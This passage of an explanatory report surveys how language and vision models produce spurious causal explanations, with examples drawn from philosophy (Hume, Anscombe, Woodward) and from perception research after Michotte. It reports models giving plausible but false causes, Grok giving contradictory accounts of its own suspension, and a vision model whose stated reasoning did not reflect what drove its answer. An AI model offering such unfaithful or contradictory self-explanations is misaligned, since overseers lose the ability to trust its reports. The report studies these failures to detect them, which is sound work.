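# Detecting spurious causal explanations produced by language and vision models

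## What makes a causal explanation spurious

A causal explanation states that something happened, or is the case, because of something else. Many people now ask for such explanations from large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and from vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. The answers are nearly always fluent, but some are spurious because they name a cause that did not produce the effect, claim a causal link that does not exist, or reverse cause and effect. Research on detecting these errors draws on statistics, machine learning, and an older literature in philosophy and psychology about what causes are and how people come to believe in them.

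In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 the job of speeding up a numerical program by choosing among twelve instructions to the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code. Over ten rounds, the program became at most 1.3% faster. The model hypothesized that vectorization, which lets a processor handle several numbers at once, would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to wait for data from slower memory. Most programmers would find this plausible, but the miss rate stayed close to 22.17% in all ten rounds. Chacón Sartori suspects that the gain came from something unmeasured, perhaps the way the processor fetches data in advance. That is also a guess, and the gain was tiny, but the flat miss rate is strong evidence against the model's explanation.

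The speed of a program is a fact outside the model, so this was an explanation of the world. A self-explanation is a model's account of why it gave a particular answer. The two are easy to confuse when a model talks about itself. In August 2025 the platform X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and users asked Grok why. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers. There was little to check them against. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reported no official explanation, and Gizmodo found only a vague reference to "inappropriate posts". These answers were about Grok, but they were explanations of the world because they concerned an act of the platform, about which a chatbot has no special knowledge.

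### Five ways to get a cause wrong

The crudest error is to name something with no link to the effect. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 4,145 short texts with multiple-choice questions about causes, includes this error among its wrong answers as the "irrelevant fact", an option that the text supports but that has no causal bearing on the question. One text describes a 58-year-old man whose heart muscle is short of blood because a clot has blocked a coronary artery. The text also gives his admission date, which is correct but does not explain the shortage of blood.

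Two things can also vary together because a third, called a confounder, causes both. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, uses the standard example of ice-cream sales and attendance at swimming pools, which rise and fall together because of hot weather. Selection can produce a similarly misleading correlation without a common cause. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, describe a hypothetical university several decades ago where women outperform men. The women do better because they had to be exceptionally good to be admitted, not because being a woman raises their marks.

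Some spurious explanations identify a real causal link but reverse its direction. This happens easily in fault diagnosis, where the component that raises the alarm is often affected by the failure rather than the source of it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that search for the origin of failures in cloud software. Its list of errors includes "confused provenance", which means blaming the component that observes a symptom, and the related error of inferring a cause that comes later than its effect.

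A milder mistake is to present an indirect cause as a direct one. Heat leads to more beach rescues by bringing more people into the water. Someone who thinks the link is direct may overlook the option of closing the water on hot days. A cause is direct only relative to the set of variables being considered, because one can nearly always add another step between it and its effect. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that language models were more likely to accept indirect and reversed links as direct causes than to accept other false links.

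The remaining error is the hardest to spot because the general knowledge behind it is correct, so a reader who checks the explanation against a textbook will find it confirmed. For example, smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, but that doesn't establish that smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) organizes its survey of the field around this distinction between general and particular causal relations. The compiler case is another example. Fewer cache misses usually make programs faster, but they apparently didn't speed up this program over these ten rounds.

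In this report, a causal explanation is spurious if the cause it names did not produce the effect, whatever the evidence suggested at the time. Riddell and colleagues base their label "spurious causal attribution" on evidence instead, applying it to links that neither the alerts nor the known structure of the system support. Their label could therefore apply to a lucky guess that names the true cause.

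### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Most technical work on these errors uses causal graphs, in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly causes the second. The arrows may not form a loop. Jin and colleagues define the terms, some of which come from family trees. A direct cause is a parent, and any variable with a path of arrows leading to the effect is an ancestor. A confounder has arrows to both of the variables in question. A mediator lies between them, as the number of swimmers lies between heat and rescues. A collider receives arrows from both, as university admission does from sex and ability in the example above. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) observes that people usually explain an unexpected event by a single chain of causes, even when the real structure is a complex graph.

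A made-up beach makes the rest concrete. Over 100 hot days and 100 cool days, an ice-cream kiosk opens on 80 of the hot days and 20 of the cool ones. A swimmer needs rescue on 50% of hot days and 10% of cool days, whether or not the kiosk is open. The counts come out like this:

| | Hot days with a rescue | Cool days with a rescue | All days with a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiosk open | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 of 100 |
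| Kiosk closed | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 100 |

Someone who looks only at the right-hand column will conclude that ice cream is dangerous. Psychologists call the gap of 24 percentage points the contingency, or ΔP, and they use the term "causal illusion" for belief in a link that the available evidence does not support. The gap disappears within each kind of weather. The graph has arrows from weather to kiosk and from weather to rescues, but none between kiosk and rescues.

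The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels, which Jin explains with a headache and an aspirin. Questions about association concern which things occur together, such as how often I take an aspirin when I have a headache. They are written with the conditional probability P(Y | X), the probability of Y among the cases where X holds. At the beach, P(rescue | open) is 42% and P(rescue | closed) is 18%.

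Intervention asks what happens if somebody acts: if I take an aspirin now, will my headache go away? The notation is P(Y | do(X)), where do(X) means setting X from outside and leaving the rest of the system to respond. In the graph, this amounts to erasing every arrow that points into X. Suppose the town council forces the kiosk to open every day. The weather no longer decides when it opens, so an open kiosk no longer signals heat, and the two calculations part company:

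P(rescue | open) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42

P(rescue | do(open)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30

Both lines use the same rescue rates for hot and cool days (0.5 and 0.1) and differ only in the weights. Of the days when the kiosk opened without intervention, 80% were hot, compared with half of all days. The same calculation gives 30% when the kiosk is forced shut, so the kiosk doesn't affect the rate of rescues.

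A counterfactual concerns what would have happened had something been different. The notation P(Y<sub>x</sub> = y) means the probability that Y would have been y had X been x. Suppose that on one hot Saturday the kiosk was open and a lifeguard rescued a swimmer. Would the swimmer still have needed rescue if the kiosk had stayed shut? If the kiosk never affects whether anyone needs rescue on any given day, the answer is certainly yes. The 18% for closed days and the 50% for hot days are irrelevant because a counterfactual holds everything else about that Saturday fixed, including the current and the swimmer's tiredness.

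Explanations of particular events are claims at this third level, or close to it. "The kiosk caused Saturday's rescue" usually implies that the rescue would not have happened without the kiosk. The exceptions involve backup causes. For example, one lifeguard can save a swimmer even if a second lifeguard would otherwise have done so. For most practical explanations, asking whether the event would have happened without the proposed cause is still a good test.

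Data from a lower level do not in general settle a question at a higher one. In the beach example, the table fits the graph in which weather drives both kiosk and rescues, but it fits equally well a graph in which the kiosk drives the weather and the weather drives the rescues. Under that second graph, forcing the kiosk open would bring 42% rescues instead of 30%. We reject it because we know from outside the table that kiosks do not heat the air. With less familiar variables, we may have no such knowledge. Jin and colleagues generated 6,325 graphs of two to six variables and found that they produce only 2,376 distinct patterns of correlations, so a given pattern fits between two and three graphs on average.

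Experiments can likewise fail to settle counterfactuals. Suppose that on another beach, an open kiosk tempts a weak swimmer across the bay on half of the hot days and keeps such a swimmer in the queue on the other half. On cool days, it tempts a swimmer on one day in ten and keeps one in the queue on another one in ten. The rescue rates are again 50% on hot days and 10% on cool days, whether the kiosk is open or shut, and the council's experiment again gives 30% either way. But on this beach, every rescue on an open day would have been avoided with the kiosk shut, so the kiosk caused each of them even though its average effect is zero. Telling the two beaches apart requires knowing something about how the kiosk affects swimmers, which can't be learned from rescue counts.

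Some studies of language models use Pearl's names more loosely. For Li and colleagues, the lowest level is finding the cause that a text states or implies, and intervention means predicting what a new action would do in the situation the text describes. In the heart patient's case, the model would have to infer from the written record that opening the artery would restore blood flow. Zhao and colleagues state that their textual "intervention" differs from the classical notion. A good score on such a task is therefore evidence of careful reading, and only indirectly evidence that a model can work out causes from data.

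### Plausible, true, faithful

An explanation's plausibility, truth and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds, which depends on the reader. Truth is whether it matches what happened in the world. Faithfulness applies to a model's explanations of its own answers, and is how far they identify what determined those answers.

Consider an invented patient with a cough and a fever. A vision-language model receives her chest X-ray, answers "pneumonia", and adds that infection has filled part of her right lung with fluid. Suppose that this is exactly what ails her. Suppose also that the answer depended on a small mark in the corner of the image, which shows that the picture came from a portable scanner of the kind hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds. Crop the mark and the model answers "healthy". The medical explanation is then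 true, and it played no part in the answer. Other explanations of the same case combine the properties differently:

| Explanation | Plausible to a doctor | True of the patient | Faithful to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection has filled part of the lung with fluid | Yes | Yes | No |
| She caught the infection from her pet cockatiel | Hardly | Yes, in this case | No |
| Years of smoking brought it on (she never smoked) | Yes | No | No |
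| The answer followed from the scanner's mark | No | Says nothing about her illness | Yes |

Which property matters depends on the decision the reader has to make. A doctor treating this woman needs a true account of her lung and can ignore how the model arrived at it. A hospital deciding whether to use the model on future patients needs a faithful explanation, because many of their X-rays will lack the mark. Plausibility helps with neither decision, but it is the only one of the three properties that a reader can judge from the text alone.

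People mistook explanations of a model for explanations of the world before chatbots existed. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examine methods that explain a model from outside, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced its decision. They argue that such methods explain the model, not the world, but users take the results for discoveries about the world. A radiologist may read a highlighted region as diseased tissue when the model was responding to an imaging artefact that the highlighting failed to capture. The highlighting is then wrong about the model, and the radiologist also mistakes it for a finding about the patient.

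Faithfulness is also a kind of causal truth, with the model as the system under study. "I answered pneumonia because of the fluid" is a claim about what produced the model's output, and it is spurious if the fluid did not produce it. Such claims can be tested with the same tools as other causal claims. Cropping out the mark is an intervention, and most measures of faithfulness rest on a change of that sort. But claims about the model and claims about the patient need different evidence. Evidence that the woman has fluid in her lung does not show why the model answered as it did, and even a perfect record of the model's computation would not show what is wrong with her.

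### Why training on text favours "because"

Pretraining makes the actual continuations in the training text as probable as possible by adjusting a language model's parameters to minimise the average of −log p(y | x), where x is the text so far and y is its continuation. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places this objective on the first level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, because it fits P(Y | X) and does not separate associations that would survive an intervention from those that would not. For example, a model trained on a lifeguard's diaries would be right to expect a rescue after the words "the kiosk was open". This is sound as prediction and becomes an error only if the model treats the association as causal and advises closing the kiosk to prevent rescues.

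One possible reason GPT models assert causal relations where there are none, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that writers mark causes with phrases like "led to" and "therefore" but rarely record that two events were unrelated. Shared vocabulary also seems to contribute, since the models in *CLEAR-3K* (2025) were more inclined to accept one statement as the explanation of another when the two used similar words. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues describe models of the Chinese Qwen family that often decline to infer a cause even when the text gives enough evidence for one, perhaps because later training made them cautious.

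Human taste adds to the pressure because, according to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), developers optimise language models and image generators for output that a human judge finds plausible. Chacón Sartori describes the consequence using the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. A judge who cannot see the miss rate has only the loveliness of the cache explanation to go on, and will reward it.

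A model trained on text may learn more than associations, because text also records experiments. When a model repeats that smoking causes lung cancer, it repeats a conclusion that researchers reached with much better evidence than a bare correlation. Sceptics call such models "causal parrots", a phrase that Jin takes from Zečević and colleagues while noting that others dispute how much such repetition proves about a model's inability to reason. Repetition will usually give the right answer to general questions that researchers have already answered well. Particular cases are harder, because nobody has yet written down why this program sped up or what made this patient ill, and the closest training text is about programs and patients in general.

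## Seeing a cause and judging that there is one

Anyone who calls a causal explanation spurious assumes some account of what would make it true and how to find out. The beach example relied on a table of counts and a council order, but most causal beliefs start more simply. Someone watches one billiard ball strike another and is immediately sure that the first made the second roll. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether such a person sees the causation or adds it in their own mind, and psychologists have studied the question since the 1940s by asking people what they see when simple shapes move.

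### Hume's missing impression

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that nobody sees a cause at work. His first premise is that every simple idea copies an impression, meaning something a person has sensed or felt. An idea that matches no impression is therefore suspect. Hume questions the idea of necessary connection, which is the thought that a cause makes its effect happen rather than merely preceding it.

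Hume claims that the senses do not provide the matching impression in a single collision. We see one ball move and then another. If we also saw the first ball's power to move the second, a person who had never seen a collision could predict the result, but no such person could. As far as they could tell from the first motion, both balls might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back.

Hume doesn't find a cause by looking inward either. Someone who raises an arm is aware only of the decision and then the movement, not of the nerves and muscles in between, even though they may seem to feel a cause. People learn from experience that the will can move the fingers but not the liver, and they cannot say why.

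The last premise is that a hundred similar collisions contain nothing that was absent from the first, yet people start to talk of cause and effect only after seeing many. Repetition changes the observer, who now expects by habit that the other ball will move when the first one does, and who feels the mind's transition from the sight to the expectation. Hume concludes that this feeling is the impression behind the idea of connection, and that the events themselves seem "conjoined, but never connected".

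Hume defines a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. A companion definition mentions the observer, whose thought always passes from the first object to the second. He also makes a different claim, which he treats as a restatement of the first definition, that without the first object the second would never have existed. If a barometer falls before every storm, its falls fit the first definition, but jamming the needle would not have prevented any storm.

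### Anscombe and Siegel

G. E. M. Anscombe rejected Hume's claim about the single collision. In her 1971 Cambridge lecture *Causality and Determination*, she pointed out that ordinary reports of what people see are full of causal verbs. Hume had challenged readers to name a case in which an observer can plainly see a cause produce its effect, and Anscombe offered cutting and drinking. Children learn to use words like "push", "carry" and "burn" for what they see in front of them, and only later learn the general word "cause", as an abstraction from these.

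A follower of Hume can reply that the verb "see" is poor evidence of what vision supplies, since people also say they see that the neighbours are on holiday when all they see is a full letterbox. But Anscombe also turned Hume's standard against him. If only bare sensation counts as seen, then Hume's observer doesn't see a billiard ball approach either, only a round white patch in successive positions. Anyone who counts the ball and its motion as seen needs a further reason to exclude the push. This argument works well against Hume's premise, but it does not settle where seeing stops and inferring starts, which depends partly on how vision works.

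Anscombe also denied that a claim about a particular cause implies a general law. She held that an effect derives from its cause, and that one can know it does without knowing that similar causes always have similar effects. A doctor may be confident that a patient caught an illness from a certain visitor even though most people who met the visitor stayed well.

Susanna Siegel distinguishes two claims. The first is that people can see causal relations, which requires a causal relation to be there. The second is that a visual experience can represent one thing as causing another, rightly or wrongly, much as it can represent two equal lines as unequal. Siegel argues for the second claim by comparing experiences that differ in how they feel. An example from Rolfs, Dambacher and Cavanagh (2013) illustrates this kind of argument. You slam your car door just as the streetlights come on, and you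 have an eerie but compelling sense that the slam turned them on. On another evening, the same two events coincide but seem unrelated. The sounds and lights are the same both times, so something else must explain the difference. Belief probably doesn't explain it, because on neither evening do you think that car doors control streetlights. That leaves the possibility that one experience represents a causal link and the other does not.

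Attention or a flicker of surprise might also explain the contrast, so Siegel's conclusion depends on how well such alternatives can be ruled out. Another objection is that causation involves obscure matters, such as what would have happened otherwise, that seem unlikely to be part of experience. Siegel resists this objection, which is reasonable because people see water without seeing that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. They might likewise see causation without seeing everything it involves.

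Hume's view that causation is only a regular pattern of events could be true even if Siegel is right that we can see causation. Habit may change how a collision looks, as learning to read changes how a page looks. Someone who has seen many collisions might then see one ball push another, even though the push is only an instance of a regular pattern.

### Michotte's squares

The psychologist Albert Michotte used experiments to address the dispute. His book *La perception de la causalité*, first published in 1946, reports 95 experiments, nearly half of them on a single effect. In this effect, a black square moves at constant speed towards a stationary red square, touches it and stops. At the same instant, the red square moves off in the same direction at the same speed. Viewers see the black square bump into the red one and send it off, which Michotte called the launching effect. If the black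 square keeps moving after contact, so that the two travel together, viewers see it push or carry the red one, which he called entraining.

The squares were actually thick lines painted on a rotating paper disc, which viewers saw through a narrow slit. Michotte could change only the timing or only the distance by painting the lines differently. When the red square started moving 70 milliseconds after contact, reports of launching became less common. At around 100 milliseconds, observers usually reported a delayed launch, in which the red square seemed to stick to the black one before leaving. From 154 milliseconds on, they saw two independent movements. Gaps in space weakened the impression less than delays did. At high enough speeds, observers sometimes still saw a launch across a gap of half a metre. The best speeds were between 200 and 400 millimetres per second, and at 100 to 150 the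 blow looked weak.

Viewers' impressions of these displays don't match the mechanics of collisions. White (2025) points out in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* that two colliding bodies exert equal and opposite forces, so the red square stops the black one just as truly as the black one moves the red. Viewers almost never mention the stopping. They also misjudge the forces as unequal. Participants in *The Causal and Force Perception and Their Perceived Asymmetries in Flight Collisions* gave the launching object an average force rating of 40.5 and its target 36.1. Even the standard display, with equal speeds before and after contact, is an extreme case that never occurs in real collisions.

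### Which of Michotte's findings hold up

Michotte was often the only observer in his experiments, sometimes joined by two colleagues who knew the research well, and he did no statistical analysis. White therefore repeated and extended a selection of the experiments with 100 first-year psychology students in Cardiff, in two groups of 50. He registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data, and the people who ran the sessions did not know what he expected. Eight of the 14 experiments were on launching and six were on entraining. The students saw each display once and, in most experiments, rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The black square made the red square move by bumping into it". They were asked to report their visual impression rather than their thoughts about it.

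Six of White's 18 hypotheses held, six held in part and six failed. The table gives some of the results for launching, as average agreement that the black square moved the red one. The scale's midpoint is about 5.

| Change to the standard display | What Michotte reported | White's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clear launching | 8.62 |
| Red square waits 200 milliseconds | No launching from 154 milliseconds on | 4.70 |
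| Black square stops about 90 mm short | Launching can survive far larger gaps at high speed | 2.68 |
| Four more red squares set off one after another | No launching, unless the viewer stares at the point of contact | 2.88, wherever viewers looked |
| Black square goes back after contact | No launching | 7.90 |
| Red square is already moving and keeps its speed after contact | Launching | 1.88 |

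The basic effect is reliable. Ratings stayed between 7.60 and 9.12 when White varied the size of the squares from 2.5 to 93 millimetres. Ratings fell steadily as the gap widened, from 6.32 at 3 millimetres, and rose slightly with speed, as Michotte would have expected. When both shapes were less than a millimetre wide, viewers tended to see one object pass across the other, which also agrees with Michotte.

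The clearest conflict concerns delay. White's students noticed very short delays, and their ratings of launching were already lower at 33 milliseconds. But after about 67 milliseconds the ratings stopped falling, and agreement that the red square moved independently never rose above 2.70. One explanation is that the students no longer saw a launch but still judged that the black square must have been responsible. White thinks this is possible and cannot rule it out.

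The wording of the question matters because ratings in such studies mix what people see with what they take the question to mean. Sanborn and colleagues found low causal ratings with gaps as small as 2 millimetres, but they had asked whether the blocks came from a real collision. Anyone who noticed the gap would say no, whatever their impression. White asked only whether one square made the other move. Thresholds from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare. According to White, ratings in *Phenomenal Causality and Sensory Realism* (Meding, Bruijns and colleagues, 2020) were only slightly above the middle of the scale even with no delay.

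The row with the extra red squares is the most informative for theories of the effect. The complete launching display is still on the screen, with contact and no delay, but most of the causal impression is gone. Some psychologists have proposed an innate mechanism that responds whenever those conditions are met, and such a mechanism should have responded here. Michotte's own theory, that viewers see the red square's motion as a continuation of the black square's, has the same difficulty.

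White also discusses the idea that people interpret such displays through stored memories of pushing and pulling things with their own bodies. This would bring back the inward source that Hume dismissed, though it concerns forces felt on the body rather than the power of the will. Entraining gives the idea some support, because lifeless objects could not produce it without a change of speed, but it resembles a hand pushing a cup. The idea is hard to test because its supporters have not specified which experiences are necessary.

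### Adaptation as evidence of perception

If viewers infer that one shape moved the other, their reports should depend on reasoning and habit. But if the visual system detects launches directly, they should produce the same effects that colour and motion do, such as adaptation. For example, people who stare at a waterfall for a while and then look at the rocks beside it see the rocks drift upwards, because prolonged exposure has changed how the parts of the visual system that process downward motion respond.

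Rolfs and colleagues looked for a similar aftereffect with launches, and Ohl and Rolfs (2025) give a detailed later version of the experiment in *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*. Their test displays are ambiguous. One disc moves towards another and stops when the two partly overlap, and the other then moves away. With little overlap this looks like a launch, and with complete overlap it looks like one disc passing over a stationary one. Before adaptation, the eight observers were equally likely to report a launch or a pass when the overlap was about 60%. They then watched 320 clear launches before the first test display, and 16 more before each later one. When these launches moved in the same direction as the test, the overlap at which both reports were equally likely fell to 40%, so some displays that had looked like launches now looked like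 passes.

Watching hundreds of moving discs might have this effect for reasons unrelated to causality, so Ohl and Rolfs used "slips" as a control. In a slip, the first disc passes right over the second and stops on the far side before the second moves. The motions resemble those in a launch, but viewers usually see two unrelated movements. Slips in the same direction as the test moved the balance point only to 55%, a quarter of the shift that launches produced. The aftereffect of launches carried over to discs moving at half or twice the speed and largely carried over to discs of other colours. It hardly carried over to launches in the opposite direction.

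The argument that this is perception and not inference rests largely on where the effect occurs. Kominsky and Wenig (2025), in *Causal Perception(s)*, tracked participants' eyes while they watched 400 adapting events. The participants then shifted their gaze, so that a test display could fall on the same part of the retina as before but elsewhere on the screen, or on the same part of the screen but elsewhere on the retina. Adaptation was stronger at the matching place on the retina, where it produced 5 to 10 percentage points more reports of passing. Viewers who were tired of answering "launch", or who had reasoned about the sequence, would have no reason to change their answers depending on which part of the retina the light reached. In *The Spatial Specificity and Recovery from Visual Adaptation in Causality Perception* (2026), Van Zantwijk, Rolfs and Ohl found that the effect was even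 more local. It disappeared when the adapting and test displays were three degrees apart, roughly the width of two fingers at arm's length.

In *Causal events enter awareness faster than non-causal events*, Moors, Wagemans and de Wit showed flickering noise to one eye, which temporarily keeps people from noticing what the other eye sees, and gradually strengthened the display in the other eye. Participants detected launches sooner than non-causal displays, although they only had to report seeing anything at all. White cautions that people may simply be more ready to report some displays than others.

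Critics can accept much of this and still deny that anyone sees causation. Lance Rips's *Causation From Perception* (2011) sets out the main rival to Michotte's view, on which the display triggers a memory of pushing or pulling, just as the sight of a familiar shape leads people to classify it as a cup or a dog. Rips reviewed work on infants, animals, brain damage, context and individual differences, and found no reason to prefer Michotte's account. The later adaptation studies count against a version of the rival view on which vision supplies only bare motions, because a memory of pushing has no obvious tie to one part of the retina. They do not rule out a version on which early vision picks out a distinctive pattern of movement and memory supplies the thought that it was a push.

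Kominsky and Wenig's results make it hard to claim that vision detects causality as such. Displays in which the second object shattered, changed colour or moved only because something else passed on the blow all produced the launching aftereffect. Entraining did not, even though viewers call it causal. *Retinotopic adaptation reveals distinct categories of causal perception* (Kominsky and Scholl, 2020) had already reported that entraining does not produce this aftereffect. When Kominsky and Wenig used test displays that were ambiguous between launching and pushing, adaptation to entraining shifted reports towards launching, and adaptation to launching shifted them towards pushing. A single moving disc had no such effect. Kominsky and Wenig conclude that there are at least two visual categories, and that the full impression of causality depends only partly on the features that adapt. They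 excluded people who could not reliably tell the test displays apart. In the first experiment, these exclusions and a few eye-tracking failures removed 34 of the 114 recruits.

This leaves open the question in *seeing causes* of whether viewers of such displays perceive causal interactions or only movements. The adaptation studies are good evidence that vision distinguishes launches from passes at an early stage, but it is still open to interpretation whether vision thereby represents one thing as causing another. Siegel has a similar reason for thinking that Michotte's data do not settle the question.

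### Seeing a push and knowing better

Viewers see one object launch another without believing that any push occurred. They know, as *Exploring the influence of self-identification on perceptual judgments* puts it, that the objects are only geometric shapes moving on a uniform background. Other visual illusions also persist despite what the viewer knows, as when two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them.

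In 1992, Anne Schlottmann and David Shanks directly tested whether seeing a cause is separate from judging that there is one. They placed launches within longer sequences in which a change in the second shape's colour also predicted its movement, so viewers could learn that the movement depended on the colour change and not on the collision. *Causal processing and schizotypy* (Jolley, Jones and Hemsley, 1999), which used the same task, reports that judgements of whether the collision was necessary followed contingency more closely, while ratings of perceived causality followed only closeness in time and space. The same people's answers about the same display therefore depended on different evidence when they reported an impression than when they reported a conclusion.

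Rips's rival view is also consistent with this result. Someone who recognises a dog in a pencil drawing still recognises it after being told that the drawing is graphite on paper, and recognition by shape does not depend on statistics. So the separation shows that the impression persists despite what a person has learned, but it does not show that the impression is purely visual.

In practice, people also mix the two kinds of answer. White describes an experiment by Bechlivanidis and colleagues with a delay of 250 milliseconds. When people saw this display first, they gave it an average causal rating above 60 on a 101-point scale. After they had seen one ordinary launch, they rated it below the midpoint. A visual impression should not change so much after three displays, so at least some participants were probably giving a judgement. Kominsky and Wenig cite another study in which the answer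 to one display influenced the answer to the next, and *Choice- and trial-history effects on causality perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder* examines such short-term biases in patients.

Expectation also plays a role, though perhaps not the one Hume gave it. In *Perception of causality depends on sensory uncertainties and biases in collision events*, Maninger, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people to predict where the second object would go after a collision and to rate how causal various collisions looked. For all but two of them, ratings tended to fall as the object's path became less physically plausible. The results fit the idea that people attribute causality when an outcome matches an internal prediction, but it is unclear where such predictions come from. White notes that infants of about six months already respond differently to launches than to non-causal displays.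 Hume could answer that six months is long enough to form habits, and these experiments don't show otherwise.

### Woodward on what a causal claim says

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward starts from what people use causal knowledge for. He proposes that X causes Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention that changed X would change Y or the probability of Y. The claim is about what would happen, so it can be true even if nobody ever intervenes. The relationship between X and Y has to hold only under some range of changes, so it need not be a law without exceptions.

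The council's order to open the ice-cream kiosk counts as an intervention only if it meets three conditions. The order alone must determine whether the kiosk opens, whatever the weather. It must affect rescues only through the kiosk, if at all, and it would fail this condition if the council also warned swimmers whenever it issued an order. It must also be unrelated to other causes of rescues, so an order issued only on hot days would not show whether the kiosk causes rescues. Moving the barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the reading, and it does not change the weather, so the reading does not cause the weather.

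Critics complain that the account is circular because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Woodward accepts that he has not reduced causation to something simpler. He replies that one can know how the council order affects the kiosk without already knowing whether the kiosk affects rescues, so the definition is still informative. Critics also object that nobody can intervene on some causes, such as the Moon, which causes tides. Woodward does not require an intervention to be feasible, as long as it makes sense to ask what would follow from it, and we can use physics to work out what would happen if the Moon were in a different orbit.

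Judging what caused a particular event takes an extra step when there is a backup cause, such as a second lifeguard who would have saved the swimmer if the first had not. Woodward's approach holds fixed what actually happened outside the causal path being tested. The second lifeguard stayed on the sand, so if we hold that fixed and remove the first lifeguard, the swimmer drowns. The first lifeguard therefore counts as a cause of the swimmer's survival.

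On this account, the black square in Michotte's display does not cause the red one to move. White generated his displays from instruction files that specified each square's position. If the black square were deleted from the file, the red one would still start moving at the same moment. The file causes both movements, so it is a confounder in the sense of the previous section.

### Three accounts of a causal error

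On Hume's account, the driver who thinks slamming the car door turned on the streetlights is mistaken in expecting a regularity that does not exist. More cases of the same kind reveal the error, as when the driver slams the door the next evening and the street stays dark. This test works badly when the regularity is real but the causal link is not. Neither the barometer's owner nor a participant who watches 400 discs arrive and 400 others leave on cue ever sees the expectation fail. Applying Hume's remark about what would have happened without the first object would expose both mistakes, but observation alone cannot test that remark.

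If visual experience can represent causation, as Siegel holds, a person can also be wrong without expecting or believing anything false. The viewer who knows about the instruction file and still sees a launch is misperceiving. Looking again doesn't help because the impression returns each time, and asking other viewers helps little if they share it. The viewer needs other evidence, such as how someone made the display or, in a physical scene, whether the two things touched. Vision can also miss a real cause. If a switch turns on a lamp after a long delay, the viewer may not see the switch as the cause.

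According to Woodward, the error is a false prediction about an intervention. Someone who thinks the kiosk causes rescues should expect fewer of them if the council shuts it, so the council could expose the mistake by shutting it and counting rescues. When nobody can experiment, an accident may provide a similar test. If the kiosk's owner breaks a leg and closes for a month of mixed weather, the closure has little to do with the heat, so the number of rescues that month is better evidence than years of ordinary records.

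Claims about a single past event are the hardest to check on any of these views. The driver can slam the car door again at moments chosen by coin toss, but no one can repeat last Saturday on the beach with the kiosk shut. Evidence for a claim about that rescue has to come from witnesses, such as a swimmer who remembers setting out across the bay for an ice cream, and from tests on other days of how kiosks affect swimmers.

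## Causes inferred from coincidence in text and data

A single coincidence can suggest a cause, as when a driver's car door seems to turn on the streetlights. Doctors, journalists and language models more often have to judge whether a pattern across many cases in a table or written account points to a cause. Researchers can test this judgment by constructing data that give no evidence of a causal link, so that any confident causal claim is unwarranted.

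### A pill that makes no difference

In general, the contingency ΔP is the difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, illustrate it with 200 patients, half of whom took a pill:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

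Here ΔP = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0. Knowing whether a patient took the pill doesn't help anyone guess whether the patient recovered.

Carro and colleagues add that a causal relationship exists whenever ΔP is not zero. That claim is too strong, because the ice-cream kiosk had a ΔP of 24 percentage points and no effect on rescues. A ΔP of zero can also hide a real benefit, for instance if the sickest patients took the pill. But someone who has only this table has no reason to think the pill helped.

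People often credit the pill anyway. In the standard experiment, participants see between 20 and 100 patients, one at a time. For each patient, they typically learn whether the patient took the pill, predict whether the patient recovered, and then find out. At the end they rate the pill from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective). When ΔP is zero, researchers take any rating above 0 as a sign of a causal illusion. A 2015 review by Helena Matute and colleagues, on which Carro and colleagues rely, describes the everyday version, in which someone takes a pill, feels better, and concludes that it works. People make this mistake even when they know of no plausible way for the supposed cause to work, and later evidence rarely changes their minds.

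The illusion is stronger when the outcome is common. If 80 patients in each group recover instead of 40, ΔP is still zero, but the number who took the pill and got better doubles. People who focus mainly on these patients, and neglect those who recovered without the pill, will find the evidence more convincing. The illusion is also stronger when the supposed cause is common, because when nearly everyone takes the pill, nearly every recovery follows it. Cold remedies meet both conditions, since most colds clear up and many people take something for them.

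The bias may be a side effect of a useful habit. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same project, cites the psychologist Fernando Blanco's view that human minds evolved to avoid missing real patterns, even if that meant some false alarms. Language models did not evolve this way, but they learned from text written by people who did.

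### Patient records with no pattern

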